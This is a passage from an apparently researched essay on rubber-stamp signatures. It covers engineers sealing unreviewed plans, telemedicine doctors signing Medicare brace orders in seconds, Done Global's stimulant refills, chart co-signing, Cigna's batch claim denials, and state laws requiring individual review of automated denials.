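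One walkway hung directly below the other. In the original drawings, long steel rods ran from the ceiling through the beams of the fourth-floor walkway and down to the second-floor one. The nut under each fourth-floor beam had to hold up only the fourth-floor walkway, because the rod carried the lower one. The steel fabricator replaced each long rod with two shorter ones, the first from the ceiling to the fourth-floor beam and the second from that beam to the walkway below. The lower walkway now hung from the upper one, so the nut under each fourth-floor beam had to hold up both. If each walkway put the same load on a connection, the change doubled the load on that nut.

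The fabricator sent the structural engineers 42 detailed drawings in February 1979, including the altered connection, and the engineers returned them ten days later with their review stamp. Investigators from the federal National Bureau of Standards later found that even the original connection would have held only about 60% of the load that the city's building code required, and the change roughly halved its capacity.

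Nobody had established that the connection was strong enough. The engineers said they expected the fabricator to design it, and the fabricator believed the engineers had done so. An administrative judge found gross negligence by Jack Gillum, who had sealed the structural drawings, and by Daniel Duncan, the project engineer who worked under him. Missouri then revoked both men's licences. One finding against Gillum was that he had not made sure the designs were sound before sealing them. He had relied on Duncan, much as the chief engineer in Case 86-2 relied on his staff. Missouri's appeals court held in 1988 that this did not relieve Gillum of responsibility for what he sealed.

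The official findings centered on a connection that each firm took to be the other's job, and they did not establish overload as the cause. Reviewing 42 drawings in ten days is not obviously impossible. The collapse is therefore evidence of the harm an unchecked drawing can do, but only weak evidence about the effects of volume. It also shows a risk in the remedy from Case 86-2, because when each engineer seals only their own part, somebody still has to check the places where the parts meet.

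### What plan stamping costs the engineer

Missouri revoked engineers' licences after 114 deaths, but penalties are usually much lighter when plan stamping has not endangered anyone. The Texas Administrative Code's *Figure* of suggested sanctions for engineers (October 2025 version) recommends a reprimand and a $1,500 penalty for sealing work that the engineer neither performed nor directly supervised. It recommends a heavier sanction, a one-year suspension and $2,500, for preprinting blank forms with a seal, and revocation and $5,000 for sealing work that endangers the public.

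Texas treats architects more severely than engineers for stamping plans they did not supervise. The architects' penalty schedule in the Texas Administrative Code, which appears to date from about 2020, recommends a financial penalty and either suspension or revocation for plan stamping. An engineer who does the same can expect to keep the right to practise.

Hawaii can fine a licensee $500 to $1,000 per violation, with each day counting separately, and can suspend or revoke the licence. The Florida Administrative Code's *Disciplinary Guidelines; Range of Penalties; Aggravating and Mitigating Circumstances* (2025) sets penalties for improperly delegating professional responsibilities, from a reprimand, a $1,000 fine and a year's probation up to revocation on the third violation. For negligence, Florida can order probation "with plans review", in which a second person checks the engineer's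 work. Of these penalties, probation with plans review is the most likely to restore the missing review time.

A fixed fine is a small cost to anyone who sells seals in bulk. Suppose an engineer charges $200 per seal and spends ten minutes on each set of plans. The $1,500 fine in Texas would equal the income from about eight seals, or a little over an hour of work. If one seal in a thousand led to a fine, the expected cost would be $1.50 per seal. Losing the licence is a far bigger threat, and so is a lawsuit after a failure, because the seal identifies the engineer.

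Reliable figures for what engineers charge for a seal are scarce, because disciplinary records tend to give the violation and the sanction but not the fee. There are signs of a market, however. The California Architects Board's *Enforcement Actions* lists a $2,000 fine against a civil engineer who, the board alleged, signed written proposals to provide "a professional stamp" for building permits in two cities and appeared on the projects as the architect of record. An engineer who sells only the stamp is in effect paid by the piece, as some doctors and trademark lawyers are.

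In 2022, a contractor hired a California engineer to produce plans for solar panels on a house in Minnesota, according to the Minnesota Board of Architecture, Engineering, Land Surveying, Landscape Architecture, Geoscience and Interior Design's *Stipulation and Consent Order* (2024). The engineer worked from the contractor's photographs and never visited the house. His plans said that trusses held up the roof, when it had rafters made of two-by-fours, and did not show that anyone had checked whether the roof could bear the panels. They also left an 18-inch gap for firefighters where the code required 36 inches. The homeowner found wet insulation in the attic soon after the contractor drilled into the roof.

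The engineer told the Minnesota board that he had matched the photographs to the drawings, made the calculations and emailed them back "like we normally do for all of our projects". The board found his work substandard. It fined him $7,000 and revoked his licence, but suspended the revocation while he completed probation in California, where regulators had disciplined him for incompetence and for helping an unlicensed engineer. He said that he had prepared the plans himself, so this is not purely a case of plan stamping. His remark suggests that he routinely worked this way, but the order does not give the number of other houses involved.

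Older cases fit the definition better. The Wisconsin Department of Regulation and Licensing recorded that North Carolina reprimanded an engineer in 1986 and fined him $300 for sealing a waterline plan that he had neither prepared nor supervised. Judge Griffin wrote in 2007 that Robert Kany had appealed after Florida's state board revoked his licence for sealing final drawings that he, too, had neither prepared nor supervised. One engineer was fined $300 and the other lost his licence for the same type of violation, so an engineer could hardly predict the penalty.

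Disciplinary cases that report how many documents an engineer sealed are mostly about other offences. The Maryland Department of Labor's *Disciplinary Actions* lists a $1,700 fine for sealing 15 projects on a lapsed licence, or about $113 a project. Of the 15 actions listed for 2023, nine concerned continuing education, four concerned lapsed licences, two concerned people who used an engineer's stamp without permission, and none concerned an engineer who sealed unsupervised plans. Engineers who skipped the required courses typically paid $1,500, the amount Texas suggests for plan stamping.

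### Plans that nobody complains about

Maryland's list could mean that plan stamping is rare there or that it rarely comes to light. A board can find a missed course or an expired licence in its own database, but someone has to investigate to discover that an engineer did not supervise a design, and boards mostly wait for a complaint. Hawaii's board has no investigative authority and sends complainants to a separate state office.

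Complaints can take years to arrive. In 2025 the Florida board brought a 724-count complaint against a man it accuses of signing building inspections with the seal of his father, an engineer who had died in 2018. *Florida Board*, from the construction magazine *Engineering News-Record*, reports that the case began when a contractor or agency noticed irregularities in the inspection reports. Engineers who reinspected the buildings found no safety hazards. The alleged forgery differs from plan stamping because no licensed engineer agreed to anything. If hundreds of reports could carry a dead man's seal for years, the people who received them probably checked little more than whether a seal was there.

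*Look Out for Engineering-related Forgeries* (2024), by William Huett, who directs Alabama's board, also describes a person who worked as an engineer for 15 years on a false certificate. In another of Huett's examples, a builder bought one properly sealed design for a metal building and copied the seal onto many other designs. Several boards told Huett that complaints about forged seals were rising. Electronic seals are easy to copy, and engineers do not always guard them. *Spring 2019 PEG* (2019), the magazine of Alberta's engineering regulator, reports a discipline case about a firm that had few controls on an engineer's electronic stamp from 2006 to 2017.

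Unreviewed plans are harder to detect than forged ones, since the seal is genuine. Most of them probably work, because a competent person drew them or because the design was stronger than it needed to be, so no one has a reason to complain. No board publishes how many sealed plans went unreviewed, so disciplinary records don't show whether the chief engineer in Case 86-2 was typical. The protests against that ruling suggest that many other engineers did the same. A board could roughly estimate the number by choosing sealed plans at random and asking each engineer for the calculations and correspondence behind them, which Alabama and North Carolina already tell engineers to keep.

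## Doctors' signatures on orders and charts they did not review

Doctors who sign orders online, unlike engineers who seal plans after a glance, often leave a record of how long they took, because the software can log when they opened a patient's file and when they signed. US prosecutors have used these times as evidence of fraud, so there are better figures for these doctors than for most other signers.

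Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, pays for a knee brace or a genetic test only if a doctor has ordered it and certified that the patient medically needs it. Medicare cannot examine the patient itself, so it relies on the doctor's signature much as a judge in a foreclosure relies on the affidavit.

### From a phone call to a Medicare bill

The telemarketing cases follow much the same pattern. A call centre, often overseas, phones an elderly person, persuades them to accept a brace or a test, and takes down their Medicare number. Software or office staff turn the call into a finished doctor's order, with a diagnosis and a statement that the patient needs the item. A telemedicine company puts the order in a doctor's online queue and pays the doctor a fee for signing it. The company then sells the signed order to a brace supplier or a laboratory, which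 bills Medicare.

By the time the doctor opens the file, other people have already chosen the patient, the diagnosis and the product, and the file needs only a licensed signature.

David Becerril, a doctor licensed in Washington state, signed orders for braces this way from February 2018 to September 2019. He worked for Real Time Physicians, which ran the telemarketing and the online portal. According to the Department of Justice's *Coeur d’Alene Physician Found Guilty in Telemarketing Medicare Fraud Conspiracy*, Real Time paid him $20 for each order. He looked at each order for an average of 26 seconds before signing it, and he never declined one. He had no contact with any of the patients, some of whom were dead or lacked the limb that the brace was supposed to support.

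A doctor who spends 26 seconds on each order can sign 138 in an hour and earn about $2,770 at $20 an order. Becerril was paid $37,340 in total. If every payment was $20, he signed about 1,870 orders over 19 months and, at 26 seconds each, spent about 13 and a half hours on them. Prosecutors mentioned only "hundreds" of prescriptions, so the number may be lower.

Becerril had time to review his orders, unlike Jeffrey Stephan at GMAC. He received about 100 a month, and spending 15 minutes on each would have taken 25 hours. His pay would then have fallen from $2,770 an hour to $80.

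There was enough money for a proper consultation. Medicare paid more than $1.3 million on Becerril's orders, or about $700 for each $20 signature. Real Time could have paid a doctor $100 to phone each patient and still had plenty to share with its customers. But a doctor who phoned the patients would have refused many of the orders. Real Time could sell only signed orders and paid Becerril only for those, so he would also have lost money by refusing.

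Reading the orders more carefully would have achieved little, because the files contained what the telemarketers had put there. Becerril could have spent an hour on each order and still not known that a patient had died. Doctors can properly decide some questions from a file alone, as those who review claims for insurers do, but the file has to come from someone who examined the patient.

A jury convicted Becerril on 16 counts in September 2025. In July 2026 Judge Stanley Bastian sentenced him to 40 months in prison, according to the health department inspector general's notice *Coeur d’Alene Physician Sentenced to 40 Months Imprisonment* (2026). The judge also ordered him to repay $1.25 million, more than 33 times what he had earned, and to forfeit his fees. The health care lawyer Miliambro reports in *Telehealth Medicare Fraud* that the judge said Becerril had exercised no independent medical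 judgment while working for Real Time. The company's former owner, Marc Sporn, had received a 14-year sentence in 2022.

### Other doctors in the same trade

Timothy Sutton, an Ohio doctor, worked part-time for Real Time and a second company. MedBound Times' *North Ridgeville Doctor Sentenced to Over Five Years* (2026) reports that he approved 5,519 Medicare claims for 3,417 patients between January 2018 and October 2020. At his fastest, he issued 25 prescriptions in 15 minutes, or one every 36 seconds. Prosecutors put his price at about $31 a claim, which seems to include $30,000 he asked for after learning he was under investigation. He received $142,000, or about $26 a claim.

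The companies sent Sutton orders they had already completed. The Department of Justice said that by signing them, he affirmed that he had examined each patient over a telemedicine platform. He told the court he had believed the work was legal and had become "a puppet for evil people". In January 2026 a judge sentenced him to five years and four months and ordered him to repay $5.9 million.

Oluwatobi Yerokun, who practised in Missouri, signed orders for 2,184 Medicare patients between March 2019 and April 2021. The Missouri news outlet KTTN reports that he earned $44,860 at about $20 an order. For many or most patients, he signed the order less than a minute after opening the file, and he rarely, if ever, declined to sign.

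According to his guilty plea, Yerokun made little effort to find out who had collected the patients' information, what qualifications they had, or whether the information was accurate. His certifications were false because he didn't know enough to judge whether anyone needed a brace. By that reasoning, a certification would have been false even for a patient who did need one.

Some doctors signed far more than they could have reviewed. According to the Department of Justice, a doctor named Canchola received about $30 an order and more than $466,000 in total between August 2018 and April 2019. That implies about 15,500 orders in nine months, or roughly 80 every working day. Spending 15 minutes on each would have taken 20 hours a day. At Becerril's pace, a day's orders would have taken 35 minutes.

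Other doctors signed no more orders than an ordinary clinic could handle. Sophie Toya, a Michigan doctor, signed orders for more than 2,500 patients in six months, about 20 per working day. The Department of Justice's *Doctor Convicted of $6.3M Medicare Fraud Scheme* reports that she spoke to five undercover agents for less than a minute each and prescribed each of them several braces. One of her patients got eight, for the lower back, a wrist, and both shoulders, knees and ankles. She earned about $120,000. Her case came out of an investigation called Operation Rubber Stamp.

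All these doctors earned between $20 and about $50 per order or patient, whether they signed 100 orders a month or 1,700. The fee seems to have settled at a level that pays for seconds of a doctor's time, as expected with piece rates. It also had to cover the risk of prison, which most of these doctors appear to have thought was small.

David Young, a Texas doctor, signed for more than 13,000 patients and earned about $475,000, according to the Department of Justice's *Doctor Sentenced for $70M Medicare Fraud Scheme*. A judge sentenced him to ten years. Scott Roethle, a Kansas anaesthesiologist, received three years and an order to repay $8.3 million, according to the department's *Kansas Doctor Sentenced to 3 Years in Prison*. Its *Alabama Doctor Sentenced to Over One Year in Prison* (2026) concerns Tommie Robinson, who signed orders that companies had filled in from telemarketing calls.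 He got 16 months, a shorter sentence than Becerril's, although his restitution was more than twice as large. Robinson pleaded guilty and Becerril went to trial, which probably explains part of the difference.

These are prosecuted cases, and prosecutors choose the worst. They say nothing about how long the typical telemedicine doctor spends with a patient.

### Why doctors went to prison and engineers paid fines

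Becerril got more than three years in prison for what may have been 13 hours of signing, while Texas suggests a $1,500 penalty for an engineer who seals plans that the engineer did not supervise and that endanger nobody. The acts look similar, but Becerril's signatures cost the government money, and a court can count that loss under health care fraud law.

Medicare also pays claims from across the country, so its records can reveal a doctor who signs too many orders. Anyone with the claims data could have seen that Sutton prescribed more braces than any other doctor in Ohio. Engineering boards have no such database, because each set of plans goes to a different client and permit office.

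The records did not lead to quick action. Sutton kept signing for more than two and a half years. Becerril stopped in 2019 and went to trial six years later. Medicare had the claims data throughout, but the record of how long he spent on each order was in Real Time's portal, and Real Time had no reason to report it.

Portal logs are strong evidence once investigators get them. The Department of Justice found that an Ohio doctor named Orra often signed within seconds of opening the patient's file, though her orders stated that she had done assessments that are possible only in person. If Medicare required the opening and signing times with each online order, it could check for averages as short as 26 seconds before paying. Dishonest companies would soon learn to leave files open longer, so the check would work best against careless signers and in the first months.

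### DMERx and the paperwork of an examination

Real Time built its own portal, but other companies in the trade could use DMERx, an internet platform that produced doctors' orders for braces, pain creams and other items. Its operators also connected brace suppliers, pharmacies and marketers with telemedicine companies that would provide signed orders in return for kickbacks, and they took a cut for each referral.

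The Department of Justice's *Owner of Health Care Software Company Convicted* describes a foreign call centre that pressed an undercover agent posing as a Medicare patient to accept several braces. A doctor then signed for them on DMERx. The order for one undercover agent listed tests that a doctor can perform only in person, though the doctor had never spoken to the agent.

The operators removed from orders what one conspirator called "dangerous words" that might prompt a Medicare audit, according to the Department of Justice's *CEO of Health Care Software Company Sentenced for $1B Fraud Conspiracy*. The lawyers Maniscalco and Miliambro give "telemedicine" and "phone conversations" as examples in *Telehealth Sector Wake-Up Call*. They also write that the software placed different "narratives" at random in the doctors' chart notes so that the orders would not all look the same.

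An auditor who reads a hundred identical notes will suspect that nobody examined the patients. The doctor's signature was false, and the software removed that clue by varying the notes at random, which took little effort. Reading the paperwork more carefully would have been a poor defence. The undercover agents did better because they knew what had happened on the call.

The Salina Post's *Kansas man going to prison for $1B Medicare fraud scheme* (2026) reports that suppliers billed Medicare for braces for more than 346,000 people, an average of four each. For more than 1,200 of those people, they billed for at least 21 braces each. In all, suppliers and pharmacies billed Medicare and other insurers over $1 billion and collected more than $450 million.

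A judge sentenced Gary Cox, the chief executive of DMERx, to 15 years in December 2025 and ordered him to repay more than $452 million. Brett Blackman, whose company had bought DMERx in 2017, received 19 years in October 2026. Both terms are much longer than any of the doctors' sentences described here. A Georgia nurse practitioner who ran two telemedicine companies and had written books on health care compliance got ten years in June 2026 over $136 million in false claims, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *DOJ Telemedicine Fraud Case Underscores Compliance Risks for Health Care Organizations*.

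Longer prison terms for the organisers make sense if the aim is to stop the scheme. A company that loses one doctor can recruit another for $20 an order, but the doctors have nothing to sign if nobody makes the calls and fills in the forms.

### Done Global's 30-second refills

Medicare patients usually had not asked for the braces, but customers of Done Global, a California company that treated attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) online, wanted what its clinicians prescribed. They paid a monthly subscription, and many received Adderall, an addictive stimulant. The law requires a prescription for such drugs mainly to protect the patient, and only incidentally whoever pays.

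In November 2025 a jury convicted Ruthia He, the founder of a digital health company, and David Brody, its clinical president, of conspiring to distribute controlled substances and to commit health care fraud. According to *Founder/CEO and clinical president of digital health company sentenced* (2026), published by the IRS, which took part in the investigation, the company unlawfully distributed more than 37 million pills. In July 2026 Ruthia He was sentenced to six years in prison and Brody to two, and each was fined $1 million.

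The company limited first appointments to half the length of a typical examination. After the diagnosis, the software generated a message that the patient wanted a refill, and a clinician signed the prescription. Some patients went years without seeing anyone. Clinicians kept authorising refills for people who were in psychiatric hospitals against their will, and for some who had died.

Brody prescribed 394,324 pills to 6,559 people, about 60 each. He had never evaluated these patients or opened their records. He said a refill took him only 30 seconds because he did not check the records.

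Pay and the threat of dismissal both pushed clinicians towards signing. Done paid up to $60,000 a month to clinicians who signed an Adderall prescription every 30 seconds. It fired or refused to hire those who would not go along, and it did not let clinicians discharge patients. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, prosecutors alleged that pay depended mainly on how many patients received prescriptions, not on the time clinicians spent.

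Several other people could have stopped a prescription, and some tried. Families warned the company that their children were suffering from psychosis or bipolar disorder, and three mothers testified that Done had ignored them. Insurers asked for justification before paying, but Done falsely told them that it used drug tests and had first tried other medicines, and insurers, including Medicare, paid about $12.3 million. National pharmacy chains did better and began to block Done's prescriptions in 2022, though Ruthia He set up a second company to get around them. A pharmacy chain sees prescriptions from many clinicians and does not depend on any one of them for income, so it had the information and the freedom to refuse.

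Prosecutors argued that Done's management had taken over the clinicians' decisions, not that prescribing stimulants online was illegal in itself. Federal rules during the COVID-19 pandemic allowed online prescribing without a prior visit in person, and some of Done's patients presumably did have ADHD. Brody was the sole owner of the medical practice through which Done's clinicians prescribed, so on paper a doctor was in charge. According to Ropes & Gray, prosecutors called the practice a nominal vehicle and said that managers controlled the important parts of the work.

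In December 2025 the government indicted Done Global, along with a new doctor-owned practice. Prosecutors alleged that the company kept breaking the drug laws until February 2025, eight months after they charged its founder. The Department of Justice put the company's revenue at more than $100 million.

### Co-signing the charts of nurse practitioners

Doctors also lawfully sign for a lot of work done by other people. Nurse practitioners (registered nurses with graduate training) and physician assistants examine patients, diagnose illnesses and prescribe drugs across the US. Roughly half the states let nurse practitioners do this independently. Most of the others require a written agreement with a doctor, who promises to be available for questions and, in many states, to read and sign some of the charts. Some states set the share of charts the doctor must read, while others leave it to the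 agreement.

A doctor who signs the chart of a patient seen by another trained clinician is not necessarily deceiving anybody, because the chart names that clinician and the doctor vouches only for having read it. But a doctor can comply with the rules for these signatures while reading very little of the chart.

Suppose a nurse practitioner sees 20 patients a day for 20 days a month, and the state requires a doctor to read a tenth of the 400 charts. At five minutes each, the 40 charts take three hours and 20 minutes. At Becerril's 26 seconds each, they take about 17 minutes, which would also satisfy a rule based only on the number of charts.

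Doctors often charge a monthly fee for these agreements. If the fee is $500, the careful reader earns $150 an hour and the hasty one more than $1,700. The hasty doctor can also take on more agreements. Ten would bring in $5,000 a month for under three hours of reading, while the careful doctor would need 33 hours to earn the same amount. Some states limit how many clinicians one doctor may supervise, which caps the hasty doctor's income but does not make anyone read more slowly.

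With a flat fee, unlike $20 an order, the doctor earns the same whether she approves a chart or objects to it. But she is still under pressure to approve, because a nurse practitioner who needs an agreement to work can look for a cheaper or less demanding doctor, and the law gives either doctor's agreement the same effect.

Even careful reading of a sample finds only some of the mistakes. If 2% of the month's 400 charts contain a serious error, eight do, and a random tenth of the charts will include fewer than one of those on average. The doctor usually reads the chart after the patient has gone home, so she cannot stop the treatment as a judge can refuse a warrant. But over a year she would find nine or ten errors, which is enough to notice that a nurse practitioner keeps prescribing the wrong antibiotic and to correct it. Chart review can therefore serve as training and quality control,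 but not if the doctor only skims the charts.

If patients do equally well in states that don't require supervision, supervision may add nothing, or doctors in the states that require it may only be skimming the charts. A comparison between states tests the rule as doctors actually follow it. That is the right test for a legislature deciding whether to abolish the rule or keep it unchanged, but it can't show whether a stricter rule would help. Under either explanation, doctors who collect supervision fees have a financial reason to defend the requirement.

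### What Medicare requires of a supervising doctor

Medicare's rules on shared work are stricter than a chart quota. Medicare generally pays a nurse practitioner 85% of what it pays a doctor for the same visit. If the doctor's rate is $100, putting the doctor's name on the claim brings in an extra $15, not far from Real Time's $20 a signature.

A doctor who shares a hospital visit with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant can bill the full rate only if the doctor did the substantive part of the visit, judged by time or by medical decision-making. When a resident (a doctor in training) sees the patient, the supervising doctor must generally have been present for the key part of the visit, with an exception for some simpler primary care. The record must show that the doctor met these requirements, and a countersignature alone is not enough.

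These rules resemble responsible charge in engineering because they require involvement while the work is going on, but the proof of involvement is weaker. An engineer who supervised a design has calculations and correspondence to show for it, while a doctor may have only a sentence in the chart, which she can insert from a template in a second or two whether or not she was in the room.

Claims based on time are easier to check than claims based on decision-making. An auditor can add up the time a doctor claimed for one day and spot a 30-hour total without reading any charts. Decision-making has no such daily limit, so a doctor could claim to have taken part in a hundred decisions in a day, and an auditor couldn't disprove it by adding up her claims.

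## Doctors' signatures on insurance denials and messages prepared by software

US health insurers employ doctors, called medical directors, to decide whether a treatment was medically necessary and should be paid for. A nurse can usually approve a payment alone, but many states require a doctor to make the final decision to refuse one. Unlike the doctors who signed brace orders, who were supposed to protect Medicare from suppliers, medical directors are supposed to protect patients from the directors' own employer.

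### How Cigna refused 300,000 claims in two months

Cigna, which covers or administers health plans for 18 million people, uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". ProPublica and another news organisation, The Capitol Forum, described it in 2023 from internal documents and interviews with former staff. Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses it accepts as a reason for each. When a bill arrives, software checks whether the patient's diagnosis is listed for that test or treatment. If it is, Cigna pays automatically. If it isn't, the software adds the claim to a batch of refusals, and a medical director signs the whole batch electronically without opening a patient's file. A former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

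In two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Three doctors signed roughly 264,000 of them. One of the three, Cheryl Dopke, signed 121,000, which would have taken her about an hour per working day at the average pace.

Cigna allowed its doctors about four minutes to review a request to approve a treatment in advance. At that rate, the 300,000 claims would have taken 20,000 hours, or two months' work for 100 doctors reviewing files five hours a day. Cigna's monthly statistics at the time covered a little over 70 medical directors. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team designed the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each refusal by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors, which he considered inefficient.

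Without PxDx, Cigna would probably have paid most of these claims. Former executives said that a refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process when a nurse and then a doctor reviewed it, so paying small bills was cheaper. In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without review. Its staff estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce 17,800 refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. If a proper review cost $200, reviewing those claims would have cost about $3.6 million, so refusing them would have saved money only without such a review.

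Two of the doctors also said the claims lacked basic information such as the patient's gender, so a conscientious reviewer would have had to request medical records before deciding.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, received one of Dopke's denials for a $350 blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid.

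Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. For 300,000 refusals, that would be 15,000 appeals. Reading those at four minutes each would take 1,000 hours, while reading all 300,000 claims at the start would take 20,000. In effect, Cigna reviewed a claim only if the patient had the energy to appeal.

### Cigna's defence and the lawsuits

Cigna replied that PxDx covers about 50 cheap procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests, and pays 94% of the claims it sorts automatically. The company said nobody loses treatment, because the check happens after the patient has had it. It also said that a doctor who used the wrong code can correct it and be paid, and that doctors in its network should not bill patients for what Cigna refuses. Cigna described the software as simple code matching, with no algorithms or artificial intelligence, and said the savings go to the employers and other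 clients who fund the plans.

Much of this is persuasive. If the software also paid 94% of claims at once in early 2022, it sorted about five million claims in those two months and paid 4.7 million of them immediately, and no doctor needs to sign those. Refusing a chemical peel on its code alone is also defensible, but then the insurer could state the exclusion in its policy and send the refusal without a doctor's name. Van Terheyden's letter called his test "not medically necessary" and carried a doctor's signature, which implied that a doctor had considered his case. Cigna says its medical directors review the claims where the codes don't match, but it did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers.

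Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and another group has a similar suit in Connecticut. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that in March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the California plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits, with permission to amend them, but let other parts of the case continue. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that he also accepted Cigna's argument that three of the named plaintiffs had no standing to allege that Cigna had used PxDx to deny their claims. A patient who receives a denial letter cannot easily find out whether a doctor opened the file or signed the denial as part of a batch.

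Two other patients are now pursuing the California case. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which both sides filed in August, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Under their proposed schedule, the two sides would argue until March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action. The trial date is 30 November 2027, so a court may not decide for a year or more whether signing a batch counts as reviewing a claim.

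### A target of four minutes

Cigna's doctors did open the files for more expensive treatments, which often need approval in advance, known as prior authorization. Debby Day, a medical director there for more than 15 years, reviewed cases that nurses had recommended refusing or were unsure about. In 2020 her managers told her to work faster or risk being fired, according to *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024).

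Day was slow because she checked the nurses' work, and she found mistakes in it. One nurse had listed a mother as the patient in place of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Another had recommended refusing an ultrasound of the neck when the injury was to a hip. Day said some colleagues kept pace by pasting in the nurse's draft refusal and moving on, which doctors at Cigna called "click and close".

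Cigna measured the doctors' speed every month. Rucker and Armstrong found a formula that reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors on the company's spreadsheet. It multiplies the number of cases by the time Cigna allotted to each type of case, then divides by the hours the doctor worked. A doctor who took eight minutes on each case allotted four would score 50%. Day's managers told her to reach 70%, which allows about 5.7 minutes for each of those cases if the doctor does nothing else. She asked how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, and nobody would tell her.

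Cigna disputes this account. It described Day as a disgruntled former employee, denied paying doctors according to speed or refusals, and said it did not let them rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation. It also argued that a doctor in a hurry would approve everything, since a refusal takes more work. Another former medical director, however, agreed with Day that refusing was faster because the nurses had already prepared the wording. Cigna said the four minutes were the average time its doctors took, while Day and others understood them as a maximum.

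Cigna already recorded how many cases each doctor decided and in how many hours, and used the record to find doctors who were too slow. A regulator could use the same spreadsheet to identify doctors who decided cases too fast.

### What California and Arizona now require

California enacted SB 1120 in September 2024. State law already allowed only a licensed doctor or another competent health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary, according to *SB 1120* (2024), an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Such a professional signed every PxDx refusal, so repeating that rule would have changed little.

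Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), software may not refuse, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The new part is that the doctor must decide "by reviewing and considering" the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. The law covers reviews both before and after treatment. It also covers any "algorithm, or other software tool", so Cigna could not avoid it by pointing out that PxDx is not AI.

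The law gives an insurer at most five business days to decide an ordinary request, 72 hours for an urgent one, and 30 days for a review after treatment. The state can fine insurers that miss these deadlines. The rules for health plans set no minimum time for a doctor's review and don't require insurers to log how long it took. Inspectors can examine the software, but to check the doctor's part, they would have to rely on whatever records the insurer keeps.

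A refusal sent to a treating doctor must give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, and the resulting calls might slow a signer down. Dopke signed about 3,000 refusals per working day. If one in a hundred led to a five-minute call from the treating doctor, she would spend two and a half hours a day on the phone.

The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), which took effect after 30 June 2026, is shorter. It requires the medical director to "individually review" each refusal, exercise independent medical judgment, and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. This clearly forbids signing 50 refusals with one click, but it is less clear whether it forbids signing them one at a time, at ten seconds each, after a glance at the chart. Like California, Arizona sets no minimum time and requires no log.

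In the same session, Arizona's legislators stopped requiring a doctor's signature on some denials. The Arizona House of Representatives' summary, *HB 2054*, lists the repeal of the rule that the medical director sign written refusals of prior authorization. Insurers must still keep internal records of which director was responsible, according to ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules*. Combining a stricter duty to review with no required signature is sensible if someone inspects the records, since a signature never showed whether the doctor had read anything. However, patients lose the name of a doctor to complain about.

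There is little sign so far that either law has led insurers to hire more reviewers. Arizona's has been in force for only five months, and the state's budget analysts could not estimate its cost. In their note, *HB 2175*, Moss (2025) writes that the state employees' health plan could face higher costs if the law applies to it, because its contractors might have to process by hand claims that a computer now handles, or pay claims that the computer now denies. In California, insurers objected to the cost of an early version that would have required a reviewer from the same or a similar specialty as the treating doctor. The final text requires only that the reviewer be competent to judge the clinical issues.

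For bills of a few hundred dollars, a law that really forced doctors to read the file would mostly end the refusals. Insurers may well prefer to pay, since Cigna paid for the nerve tests until refusing them became almost free. Patients would gain, but the law would create few jobs for doctors. For surgery or expensive drugs, where a refusal saves thousands of dollars, hiring a careful reviewer is more likely to be worth the money.

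### Medicare's contractors

Traditional Medicare has seldom required doctors to ask permission before treating a patient. That changed in January 2026 for more than a dozen procedures in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Under a pilot programme called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), six private technology companies check the requests. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, invited them to use AI.

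A request can be approved without a clinician, but CMS requires an appropriately licensed clinician to review every refusal "to confirm the request does not meet Medicare coverage criteria". The word "confirm" suggests that the clinician starts from a proposed refusal, which is when automation bias causes harm. Doctors may resubmit a refused request as often as they like.

Another worry is that the companies' pay depends on the requests that do not end in a paid claim, according to Hanson's Newsweek article *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*. A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal, which gives it a reason to avoid refusals that will not stand up. This incentive is weaker when fewer patients appeal. If 5% appealed, as Cigna expected of its own patients, and half of them won, a company would lose 2.5% of its income from refusals.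 The CMS safeguard would work better if the agency also reviewed a random sample of refusals and deducted payment for the bad ones.

Between January and March, CMS also wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of refusals that it questioned. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained the letters by suing the agency. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, described about 1,000 pages from an earlier release as evidence of widespread delays and refusals and of reported harm to patients. The group campaigns against this kind of automation, but *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports similar accounts from doctors and patients. Federal health officials reply that prior authorization can reduce fraud and contain costs. In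 July the Senate voted along party lines against ending the pilot.

If a company has too few staff and makes patients wait, the patients' doctors complain and the agency writes letters. If the company instead had its clinicians confirm refusals in seconds, it would clear the backlog, and nobody outside would notice until patients started to win appeals.

### Replies to patients that software drafted

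Doctors also put their names to messages. Many clinics now have software that drafts replies to patients who write through an online portal, and the doctor can edit a draft or send it unchanged. The doctor is responsible for the reply in the same way as for a letter.

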